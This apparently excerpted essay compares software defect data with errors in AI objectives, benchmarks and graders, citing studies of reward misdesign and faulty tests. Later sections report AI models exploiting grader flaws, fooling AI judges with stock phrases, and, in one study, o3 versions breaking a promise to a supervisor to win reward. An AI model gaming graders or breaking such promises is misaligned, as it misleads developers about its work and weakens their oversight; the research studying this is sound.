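Anthropic's project needed little new specification because "this program must not crash" means much the same for every program, and developers' existing fuzz tests showed where to apply it. Software converted those tests into formal statements. People still had to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, because a valid proof based on a wrong model could fail to describe the real machine.

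A proof of this kind would not catch the fault in the railway company's refund rule, because that fault never makes the program crash. To catch it, someone would first have to state the correct rule, and many programs have no complete written rules. Python, for example, has a reference manual but no precise definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, therefore had AI agents translate the standard Python interpreter function by function into Lean, another proof language. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. They have finished 4,071 functions, 16% of the total, and the work has led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

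AI can write specifications too, but less reliably than proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect several tests of this in *The proof is in the spec*. In one, formal models of real systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code they described. In another, an agent produced formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The proof checker accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the figures come from other researchers.

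A proof can be valid and useless. An AI was asked to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). It added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the formal claim covers no cases, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. Someone who read only that the claim was "proved" would not notice that the added condition had made it empty.

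Checking such statements is now a large part of the human work. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics in one of its papers. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper and exposed a real bug. Writing and auditing the definitions and theorem statements held people up more than the proofs did. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool for human review.

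Klein and colleagues put the design and programming of the seL4 kernel at a little over two person-years, or about $34 per line at the table's price. If an AI had written the whole proof for free, the kernel would have cost about as much per line as an ordinary small program. People would still have had to write and check the kernel's abstract specification, which was about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the code.

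## Errors that survive testing and errors in the requirements

An error in seL4's abstract specification could survive even a perfect proof, and tests based on that specification would not reveal it either.

In the railway company's original refund bug, the code did not match its specification. Now suppose the programmer gets the fourteen-day rule right, but the specification's writers overlooked trains that the company itself cancels. If a storm forces the company to cancel a train the day before departure, the program refunds every passenger half the fare, as specified, so the error is in the specification rather than the code.

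The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a case of this kind that reportedly killed three soldiers. A US soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a GPS receiver, saw a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The device had reset the coordinates to its own position, as its designers intended it to do after a battery change.

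Most published defect densities would not include such errors, because they count either corrections to code or code patterns that a static analysis tool flags. When customers complain about a program that follows its specification, a company may record a feature request instead of a defect. If the railway company did this after the storm, its defect density would not change. Jones's averages are an exception, because they count requirements defects separately.

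### Late errors in two military aircraft systems

Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, studied errors that nobody found until the software was in use. Glass, who worked at Boeing, read the 100 most recent error reports from each of two military aircraft systems. Project A had about 500,000 instructions and up to 150 programmers, and project B had about 100,000 instructions and 30 programmers. Glass sorted the errors into categories devised while reading the reports, and one error could belong to several.

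| Category | Project A | Project B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted logic | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Failure to reset data | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| New error caused by a correction | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong documentation, correct software | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Inadequate requirements | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Faulty temporary patch | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong comment in the code | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Condition too simple | 9 | 2 | 11 |
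| Use of the wrong variable | 6 | 4 | 10 |

"Omitted logic" means missing code. Failures to reset data and overly simple conditions are usually examples of it. Glass concluded that the programmers had not grasped the full complexity of the problem, and the cause given in one of the reports was "insufficient brain power applied during design".

Only 11 of the 200 errors involved inadequate requirements, but the true number may be higher. Glass left out users' requests for changes, some of which may have come from poor requirements. The categories also overlap, because a program's failure to handle a case that the requirements don't mention is both omitted logic and a requirements error. Glass usually had only a short handwritten report to use in classifying each error.

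The study doesn't show that omissions are more likely than other errors to survive testing, because Glass did not look at errors that testers caught early. But there is good reason to expect this, since testers can run every line of a program without noticing that a line is missing.

Testing the existing code more thoroughly may not help much with other serious errors either. The National Research Council cites a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney of aircraft software certified at the two strictest levels of DO-178B. The stricter level differs mainly in requiring tests to exercise the conditions in the code more thoroughly. German and Mooney found no discernible difference between the levels in the anomalies that remained, many of which were serious and related to safety.

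Changes to finished software are another source of late errors. In Glass's sample, 17 errors came from corrections and 11 were faulty patches. The National Research Council also reports a study of medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, in which faulty software caused 242 of 3,140 recalls. Of those 242, 192 were due to defects introduced during maintenance.

People can also misunderstand a correct specification. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) traced about 700 errors in four commercial measurement and control products to their causes. The four main causes were all misunderstandings, two about how hardware or software components should connect and two about what the whole system or one of its modules should do. Clearer documents might prevent such errors even when the original documents contain nothing false.

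### 55 aerospace incidents

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examines 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. They include 19 lost vehicles or missions, 12 close calls and seven fatal incidents. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every case they could document. Spacecraft account for 31 of the incidents, and launch vehicles, aircraft and missiles for another 18. The other six are well-known medical and commercial cases.

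| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code | 22 | 40% |
| Traditional programming error | 10 | 18% |
| Cause that nobody could reasonably have foreseen | 9 | 16% |

These categories overlap, and 24 of the incidents are in none of them. Prokop's abstract gives 16% for programming errors, but the paper's table lists ten cases. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), a bulletin on the same incidents, also gives 18%.

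Prokop traces 32 of the 55 incidents to the code or its logic, nine to stored data, eight to unexpected sensor readings, and six to operator commands. In 47 of the 55, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, so a proof that it could not crash would probably have prevented few of the incidents.

The programming category is narrow, so the other 82% were not necessarily requirements errors. It covers problems such as typing mistakes and conflicts between tasks running at the same time, and the teams had to judge which errors belonged in it. They included a missing decimal point in a Titan rocket's data file, but not a reversed sign in the software that controlled the Shuttle's main engines, which was separate from PASS.

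The figure for missing code is also subjective, because the teams asked whether extra code could have prevented each incident, and with hindsight it often could have. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line on their first overseas deployment. Prokop asks whether the requirements should have covered the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

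An earlier study of spacecraft by Robyn Lutz gives more direct evidence about requirements. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Colyer, 2017) explains that Lutz examined 87 errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, two NASA projects to explore the outer planets. All of these errors could have had significant or catastrophic effects. According to Prokop, Lutz found that requirements were their most common source. But engineers caught the errors during integration and system testing, so the study covers errors that got past earlier checks and doesn't show which ones remained after launch.

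### Frequent errors and dangerous errors

The National Research Council considers mistakes in gathering, recording and analysing requirements by far the largest class of problems that developers cause, followed by poor design for human users. It cites a study of fatal accidents, described in a book by Donald MacKenzie, in which coding errors accounted for only 3% of the failures due to developers' mistakes.

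This seems to conflict with Glass's 11 requirements errors out of 200, but Glass counted every late error, including wrong comments and manuals, while MacKenzie and the NASA teams started from accidents and other serious incidents. Jones's data suggest that both results could be correct. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, by Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, reports Jones's finding that the most severe errors generally came from requirements and the next most severe from design. Coding and documentation errors were the main sources of the two mildest grades. Coding mistakes can therefore make up most of a program's known defects while causing few of its worst failures.

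The exact shares are uncertain because most accidents have several causes, and investigators must decide which ones to attribute to the software. Security is different because the overwhelming majority of reported security flaws are mistakes in the code, according to the National Research Council.

### Bugs in proved systems

If proof removes coding errors, the remaining errors should be in the specification or in parts that the proof doesn't cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data, and each came with a computer-checked proof. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code, comparing the systems with one another, and testing them with lost and duplicated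 network messages and disk errors.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | No requirement to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A report of success after the proof program had crashed |
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Deletion of the old copy of the data before the new one was safe |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

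The protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data, are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers searched for bugs for more than eight months, and part of that search specifically targeted the protocols. CompCert's proved core had a similar record.

However, protocols are a small part of a working product. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 known bugs from four widely used systems without proofs. Only 12 of them, about 2%, were in the protocols, compared with 230 in storage and 160 in management tools. The prototypes had few of these features, so comparing the two sets of bugs is not a fair way to judge overall quality.

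The first specification bug was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that carries out a payment request twice will charge the customer double. IronFleet's code prevented this, but its specification didn't require it to. The researchers changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had promised. The second was in a sample program for Chapar, where the specification repeated a check that the program had just made, so the repeated check could never fail.

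Fonseca and colleagues argue that a proved component can fail only if its code has an error and a matching error in the specification or tools hides it. This protects well against random slips, since two people are unlikely to make the same typing mistake. It protects much less well against a misunderstanding of what users need, because the same misunderstanding can shape both the specification and the code, as it did when nobody at the railway company thought about the storm and both left it out.

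Specifications can also be correct but incomplete. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, which covers a widely used protocol that Verdi also implements, argues that formal specifications are rarely complete and that real programs remain only as reliable as their programmers' assumptions, whether people or AI wrote the code. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca's results support it. AI-written specifications also often fail to match the original, as in the tests Tolmach and Klaus collected. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably be in specifications and unproved parts.

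### Mature organisations with unclear requirements

Harter and colleagues tested whether a disciplined organisation could compensate for poor requirements. They studied a 7.7-million-line inventory system that one company developed over 20 years, while the company rose from level 1 to level 5 of the Capability Maturity Model. This comparison is better than one between different companies because the customer and the programming language stayed the same.

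Before programming began, the company and its customer rated how ambiguous each project's requirements were. A score of 1 meant the developers would use the program themselves, and 5 meant the requirements were ambiguous, incomplete and changing rapidly. The researchers analysed 6,190 defects found before the customer accepted the software and 1,355 found afterwards. They estimated what share of the defects would be severe, meaning the program stopped or an important function failed.

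| When found, and quality of requirements | Severe at level 1 | Severe at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before acceptance, clearer | 64% | 47% |
| Before acceptance, more ambiguous | 63% | 59% |
| After acceptance, clearer | 78% | 24% |
| After acceptance, more ambiguous | 82% | 29% |

Before acceptance, the severe share fell by 17 percentage points when requirements were clearer but by only 4 when they were more ambiguous. After acceptance, it fell by more than 50 points in both cases, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant. The finding that process maturity helps less when requirements are ambiguous therefore applies only to defects found before acceptance.

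After acceptance, ambiguity still raised the share of severe defects at every level, so the results don't show that a good process makes up for unclear requirements. The company and its customer reviewed each report to exclude requests for new features, which could have removed some complaints about missing requirements. The table gives only the proportions of severe and minor defects, not how many of either the customer received.

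Other companies may not see severe defects fall so quickly. Harter and colleagues cite a Hewlett-Packard programme that aimed to cut both post-release defect density and the number of serious defects tenfold. After nine years, the density had fallen sixfold, but the number of critical and serious defects had fallen only 2.5-fold.

### Inspections, prototypes and simulation

Ordinary checks can catch errors in the requirements. People can inspect a specification before anyone writes code, or work through the possible sequences of events, as Linger and Prowell did for the combination safe. A prototype lets users try a program while it is still easy to change. Harter and colleagues advise developers to clarify ambiguous requirements with the customer as well as improve their process. The National Research Council argues that a hazard analysis should have revealed the danger in the GPS receiver.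 The designers could then have required the device to reject any target too close to its own position.

Simulation and realistic tests can find cases that the requirements omit. NASA recommends testing with real sensors, for the expected length of the mission if possible, and introducing faults and unusual situations. It also recommends involving people from several disciplines, who may think of different situations.

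Engineers can test a formal specification by deliberately breaking the program and checking that the proof then fails. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that does this at random. For three IronFleet functions, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against repeated requests without making the proof fail. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the counter could reach any value after a single operation. Each operation should add one, so this result showed that the specification was too weak.

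These methods can probably remove many requirements errors, but none of the studies shows that they work as well as the checks on code. In Jones's averages, requirements defects are more likely than coding defects to reach customers, although some of the projects presumably used inspections or prototypes. Glass recommended design and code reviews and rigorous testing, but admitted that the necessary concentration is hard to achieve on complex programs.

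A prototype also helps only if someone tries the situation that the specification overlooks. Customers trying out the refund screen would probably cancel a few imaginary trips but might never ask what happens if the company cancels the train. A simulator is similarly limited because it contains only what its builders know or guess about the world. The NASA teams judged that in nine of the 55 incidents, nobody could reasonably have known enough beforehand.

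Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, write that engineers working on complicated systems such as spacecraft continue to discover requirements after the software is in use. They reject the idea that a good process can identify every requirement early in development. Long trials under realistic conditions can help reveal missing requirements, but only if observers judge each result by what users need. If observers compare results with the specification instead, they will record the half refund after the storm as a success.

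## Whether hand-written AI objectives could be made as reliable

An objective written for an AI system is often both code and specification. If its writer forgot something, there may be no other document to reveal the gap, just as nothing in the railway company's specification revealed that its writers had forgotten cancelled trains. But many objectives are much shorter than the programs in earlier sections, and people can check one page far more carefully than a million lines.

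### The case for short objectives

Suppose an objective is 50 lines long and has the same defect density as a program. If defects occur at random, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of defects.

| Defects per KLOC | Expected in 50 lines | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The top row is near the defect rate that testers find in ordinary code, and the bottom row is near the best published rates after release.

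Writing and checking a 50-line objective with extreme care would take little time or money. At 200 lines an hour, the fastest reading speed SEI recommends, one person could read it in 15 minutes, and twenty people would need five hours of work in total. At the $1,250 per line that NASA spent on the Shuttle's software before its first flight, the objective would cost $62,500, which is small compared with the cost of training a large AI model.

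AI tools can do some of the checking. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an AI auditor that reads a task's instructions and grading program and reports mistakes. They compared its reports with 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for AI systems, had fixed independently. The auditor found 14 of the 21 (67%), about the same share of defects as code inspections removed at two of the three organisations Nichols and colleagues studied. The fixes matched 58% of its reports, and some of the other reports identified real problems that the maintainers had missed.

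AI-written proofs could go further. For the cleaning robot, someone could try to prove that no sequence of actions earns reward unless the rooms end up cleaner. The attempt would fail and reveal that the robot can earn reward by dirtying a room and cleaning it again. *Vero* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build software proved to meet its specifications, describes specifications that no program could satisfy or that contradict one another. Human reviewers can miss such errors, which may come to light only when an AI attempts a proof. But attempting a proof cannot reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

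The calculation also covers only one objective, and AI developers often use many. The training run in *Avalon-M1* (2026) used 147 environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives scores. If each environment had a 50-line grader with only 0.1 defects per KLOC, the chance of at least one faulty grader would be 52%. At 1 defect per KLOC, about seven graders would be faulty.

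### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how often people get a very short objective wrong. They recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for its behaviour. Each had an hour to train a simulated creature in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The aim is for it to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible.

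The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One simple correct answer was to give 1 whenever the creature was not hungry and 0 otherwise. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 worked when the food and water were close together, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30, or 53%, failed to express the task.

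One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, a creature earns the most reward by standing at the water and drinking without ever eating, because it collects 0.3 at nearly every step and rewards add up over time. Each number looks reasonable by itself, since being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and the participant thought it better to have drunk than to have eaten. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts judged how good each situation was by itself, while only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating.

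The experts tested 4.1 different reward functions on average, but this did not reliably help them. Twenty-two experts tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had already tried another that, with at least one of three standard learning algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted.

The participants were mostly students, they had only an hour, and nobody reviewed their work, so a professional team would probably do better. But real objectives are usually harder to write, since they rarely consist of four numbers with a known right answer.

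### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Published reward functions were written with more time and read by more people. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could calculate total rewards for nine.

The first comparison was between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

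They then calculated how often a car could crash and still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for a completed trip of 10 kilometres, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a crash halfway. Ten completed trips offset one crash, so driving scores higher as long as the car crashes less than once every 105 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

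In the invented example, a corrected penalty of about −100,000 would set the limit at one crash per million kilometres. But a car that still drives badly might then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves, while writing down the true objective separately.

All nine reward functions came from research projects, one of them set in a racing video game. A mild penalty may have made the training work. All eight teams that described their methods had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The results therefore show how poorly the rewards expressed what people want from a driver, not that the trained cars chose to crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers paid too little attention to reward design.

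### Rules in ordinary language

AI companies also write objectives as documents. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out principles and examples of how its models should behave, and companies use such documents to produce training signals. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and being honest about risks. They collected answers from 12 models and had three AI judges check samples of the answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec.

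In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five models failed the check on 1.1%. Among requests on which the models had disagreed strongly, all five failed on 5.1%. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Under one principle, models were to assume that users have good intentions, while others restricted dangerous help. If a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, a model could therefore break a rule whether it helped or refused.

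The judges also disagreed about what the rules meant, and any two of them gave the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another failed it because it left out well-established theories. Programmers may disagree about what the refund rule should be, but they can run the program and agree on what it does.

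These percentages measure failures, and one ambiguous sentence could cause thousands of them. Zhang and colleagues also chose requests meant to be difficult. Their results show that the document contained contradictions and gaps, but we can't use the results to calculate a defect density or estimate how often ordinary users would notice these problems.

### Graders that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

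Developers often score an AI's code by running tests on it, both in benchmarks that compare models and in training, where passing the tests earns reward. Many of these tests come from real software projects, whose programmers wrote them to check their own fixes and did not expect anyone to use them as an objective.

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to select good tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks in 2024, and OpenAI kept 500. It later had at least six engineers audit each of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct answers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this rate does not describe the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed. Even so, 59.4%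 of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 were faulty after three expert reviews.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a newer benchmark. In one task, the instructions led models to report the name "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". More than half of the changes concerned the grading setup, such as scripts that ran unrelated tests. Excluding those and the miscellaneous edits leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* similarly estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken.

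*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used AI judges to audit SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. The judges found errors in 74% of the tasks that the model had never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding a missing sentence to one task's instructions raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

Graders written specially for a task still accept wrong answers. *TestJack* (2026) examined answers that had passed the graders of five benchmarks and looked for proof that they broke the task's requirements. It found the highest error rate in the two benchmarks whose developers had written their graders from scratch. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 106 problems from a programming contest site and found 589 faulty programs, across 74 of the problems, that the site's official tests had accepted.

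| Source | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified | At least 59% reject correct answers |
| Dan and colleagues | 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | 66% repaired or removed |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 2,001 training tasks | 55% reject correct answers |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 1,854 answers that passed | At least 26% wrong |
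| *TestJack* | Answers that passed five benchmarks | 8% to 54% break the requirements |
| Wang and colleagues | 5,041 coding tasks | 14% have a major problem |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,900 safety and alignment tasks | 42% have a major problem |

The last two rows come from an AI auditor that raises some false alarms, so the true shares may be lower. The difference between them is still informative, because a program can check an exact answer, while safety tasks often depend on an AI judge or a list of criteria.

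### Measured errors against the prediction

We can compare these results with software by solving the earlier formula for the defect density that would produce each share of faulty objectives. The sources don't give the objectives' lengths, so we assume 10 and 50 lines below.

| Objectives | Share faulty | Lines | Implied defects per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions by 30 experts | 53% | 4 | 190 |
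| Published driving rewards | 78% | 10 | 150 |
| SWE-Gym training graders | 55% | 50 | 16 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, without grading setup | 29% | 50 | 7 |
| Coding tasks audited by Wang and colleagues | 14% | 50 | 3 |

At 10 defects per KLOC, 4% of the four-number reward functions should have been wrong, but the measured share was 13 times as high. That share implies 190 defects per KLOC, which is within the 100 to 200 that SEI uses for mistakes that programmers without special training make, before any checks. The experts' reward functions were therefore about as accurate as first drafts of code, even though the experts had tested them.

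The graders look more like ordinary software, with defect densities somewhere between those found during testing and those found after release. If the average grader had 200 lines instead of 50, the implied densities would be a quarter as high, but still well above 0.1.

This evidence shows that shortness alone provides little protection. It doesn't disprove the case for short objectives, because that case assumes a level of care that nobody had given these objectives. Most of the errors also differed from the refund bug, where the programmer knew the right rule but typed "greater than 14" by mistake. The participant who chose 0.3, for example, did so deliberately.

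### Conditions behind the best software records

The Shuttle's programmers could compare their code with a written specification. The experimenters in the hungry-creature task also had a standard to check against, because they knew that success meant time without hunger. For driving, Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function matches people's interests. Partial checks are still possible. For example, nearly everyone agrees that a parked car is better than a crashed one, and that single comparison revealed flaws in seven of nine reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends this idea with a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's rankings of behaviour, but warns that the score may mislead if the rankings don't reflect what the person believes.

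Requirements are also hard to keep stable. A good driving reward depends on the region, the passengers and other road users. Even if people's wishes stay the same, the system that pursues the objective changes. Booth and colleagues tested one reward function with two learning algorithms and got average scores of 232,055 and 107. Dan and colleagues report that stronger models reach parts of a task that earlier models never reached. A grader can therefore start to fail even though nobody has edited it.

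Developers can run far more tests of an AI system in simulation than NASA could run of the Shuttle, but they still have to choose realistic situations. In simulations for *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a flaw in a vehicle's reward made it crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Testing on the roads that looked most difficult found fewer such flaws than testing on roads where plausible reward functions would lead to different behaviour.

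Keeping records of past failures should be the easiest condition to meet, because training software can log everything. But a wrong answer with a high score looks like a success in the log. By contrast, when all four Shuttle computers froze in the simulator, everyone in the room knew something had gone wrong. Researchers also share less than they could. Only one of the ten driving papers fully described its reward and training conditions, so readers of the other nine had little chance of spotting mistakes.

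Developers can add a second grader as a backup, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty graders in training, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Littlewood described the same problem in programs written by separate teams. A simple program that can halt a car may prevent a crash, but it does not correct what the car's software has learned.

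### How training finds rare defects

In ordinary software, a defect that appears once in a million uses hardly matters to most customers. Suppose an AI's grader has a flaw that a random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering.

| Attempts | Chance that the flaw appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% |

A developer who tried the grader 1,000 times would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The developer would need 30 million attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per attempt is below one in 10 million.

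Ten million attempts is a realistic number for a large training run. *Avalon-M1* reports audits of its training run every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. At 100,000 a day, the run would reach ten million in 100 days. If these were divided equally among 147 environments, each environment would get about 68,000 attempts, and a flaw in only one environment would have a 7% chance of appearing. A flaw in code that all the graders share would almost certainly appear.

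Training then makes answers that exploit the flaw more common. In GRPO, a widely used training method, a model gives several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose seven of eight answers fail and score 0, and the eighth passes only because of the flaw and scores 1. The average is 0.125. The eighth answer is 2.6 standard deviations above it and the others are 0.4 below, so the model becomes much more likely to give answers like the eighth. If the other seven had been correct, all eight would have scored 1, and training would have favoured none of them. Training therefore favours exploiting a flaw most strongly on tasks that the model cannot yet do correctly.

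The damage depends on the kind of defect. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random grading errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the grades for 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the grades were correct. But in another, the grader accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%. When certain opening phrases fooled an AI judge, 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

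Models never learn to exploit some flaws. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Learning also depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training, so a model may hit a one-in-a-million flaw ten times in ten million attempts and still not learn to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests were known to accept some wrong programs, and the amount of reward for wrong programs stayed flat. Exploiting a gap in one task's tests may teach a model nothing it can use on the next task, unlike a phrase that fools the judge, which works on every task.

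*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which leading models, given only the task description, could cheat on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%), which suggests that exploitable flaws are not rare.

Defect density is a worse guide for objectives than for programs. Testing tends to leave mainly rare faults, like most of those in Adams's data, but training can make one of them the most frequent. A grader's error rate also changes as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

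### Models that work out what the grader wants

The one-in-a-million odds apply only if a model finds the flaw by luck. A model that considers what its grader checks could find it much sooner. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training encourages such reasoning. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training.

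They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

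| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar gap appeared when the late version had to decide whether to falsify a report. In tests of harmless programming habits, such as choosing single or double quotation marks, later versions also sided more with the grader on average. However, this trend was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

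These were unfinished models, and the method relies on false beliefs that may affect behaviour in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that training can teach a model a general habit of looking for what earns reward. If so, a model with this habit will find the next flaw in a hand-written objective after the first is fixed. Ordinary training may not remove the habit either. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that serves the grader behaves identically to one that serves the developers, so training does not favour the second.

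### Revising objectives

Developers can fix an objective after the first attempt, as the Shuttle team did with its software. The most encouraging example is the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, which took 23 engineers 404 hours and would cost about $31,000 at the rate used in the earlier cost comparison. After an engineer edited a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original nor the reference solution wrote a program from the new text alone. The edit was kept only if that program passed the hidden tests.

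Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained, so at most four can be impossible to pass. If each grader were 50 lines long, that would be about 0.12 defects per KLOC, close to the best software. But this counts only tasks that are impossible to pass, and the tests may still accept wrong programs or reject some correct ones. Dan and colleagues also discarded 89 faulty tasks instead of repairing them. A company writing a driving objective could not leave out collisions just because they are hard to score.

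Other repairs have also worked. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) argues that people should maintain graders continuously, as they do programs, and reports revisions to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), AI checks and repairs reduced the share of impossible tasks wrongly marked as possible from 12.4% to 2.3%. *X-Coder* (2026) found wrong expected outputs in 12.7% of a sample of AI-generated training tasks, and 94% of the wrong outputs came from one mistake that a simple filter could detect.

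Repairs to graders can introduce new defects, just as repairs to code do. Jones gives 7% as the typical rate of bad fixes in software. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a project that strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For 53 tasks (11%), the new tests required details of one particular solution, and the project had to revise or remove them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62% of AI-written repairs to tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. *CodeAssay* (2026) shows that a careful audit can correct both wrong passes and wrong failures. Its repairs changed 170 of 1,890 grades, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

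Fixing a flaw also comes too late for a model that has already learned from it. Højmark and colleagues tested a model that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. The trained model's tendency to side with the grader on a question of coding style was more than twice the original model's.

### Learned objectives, limits and monitoring

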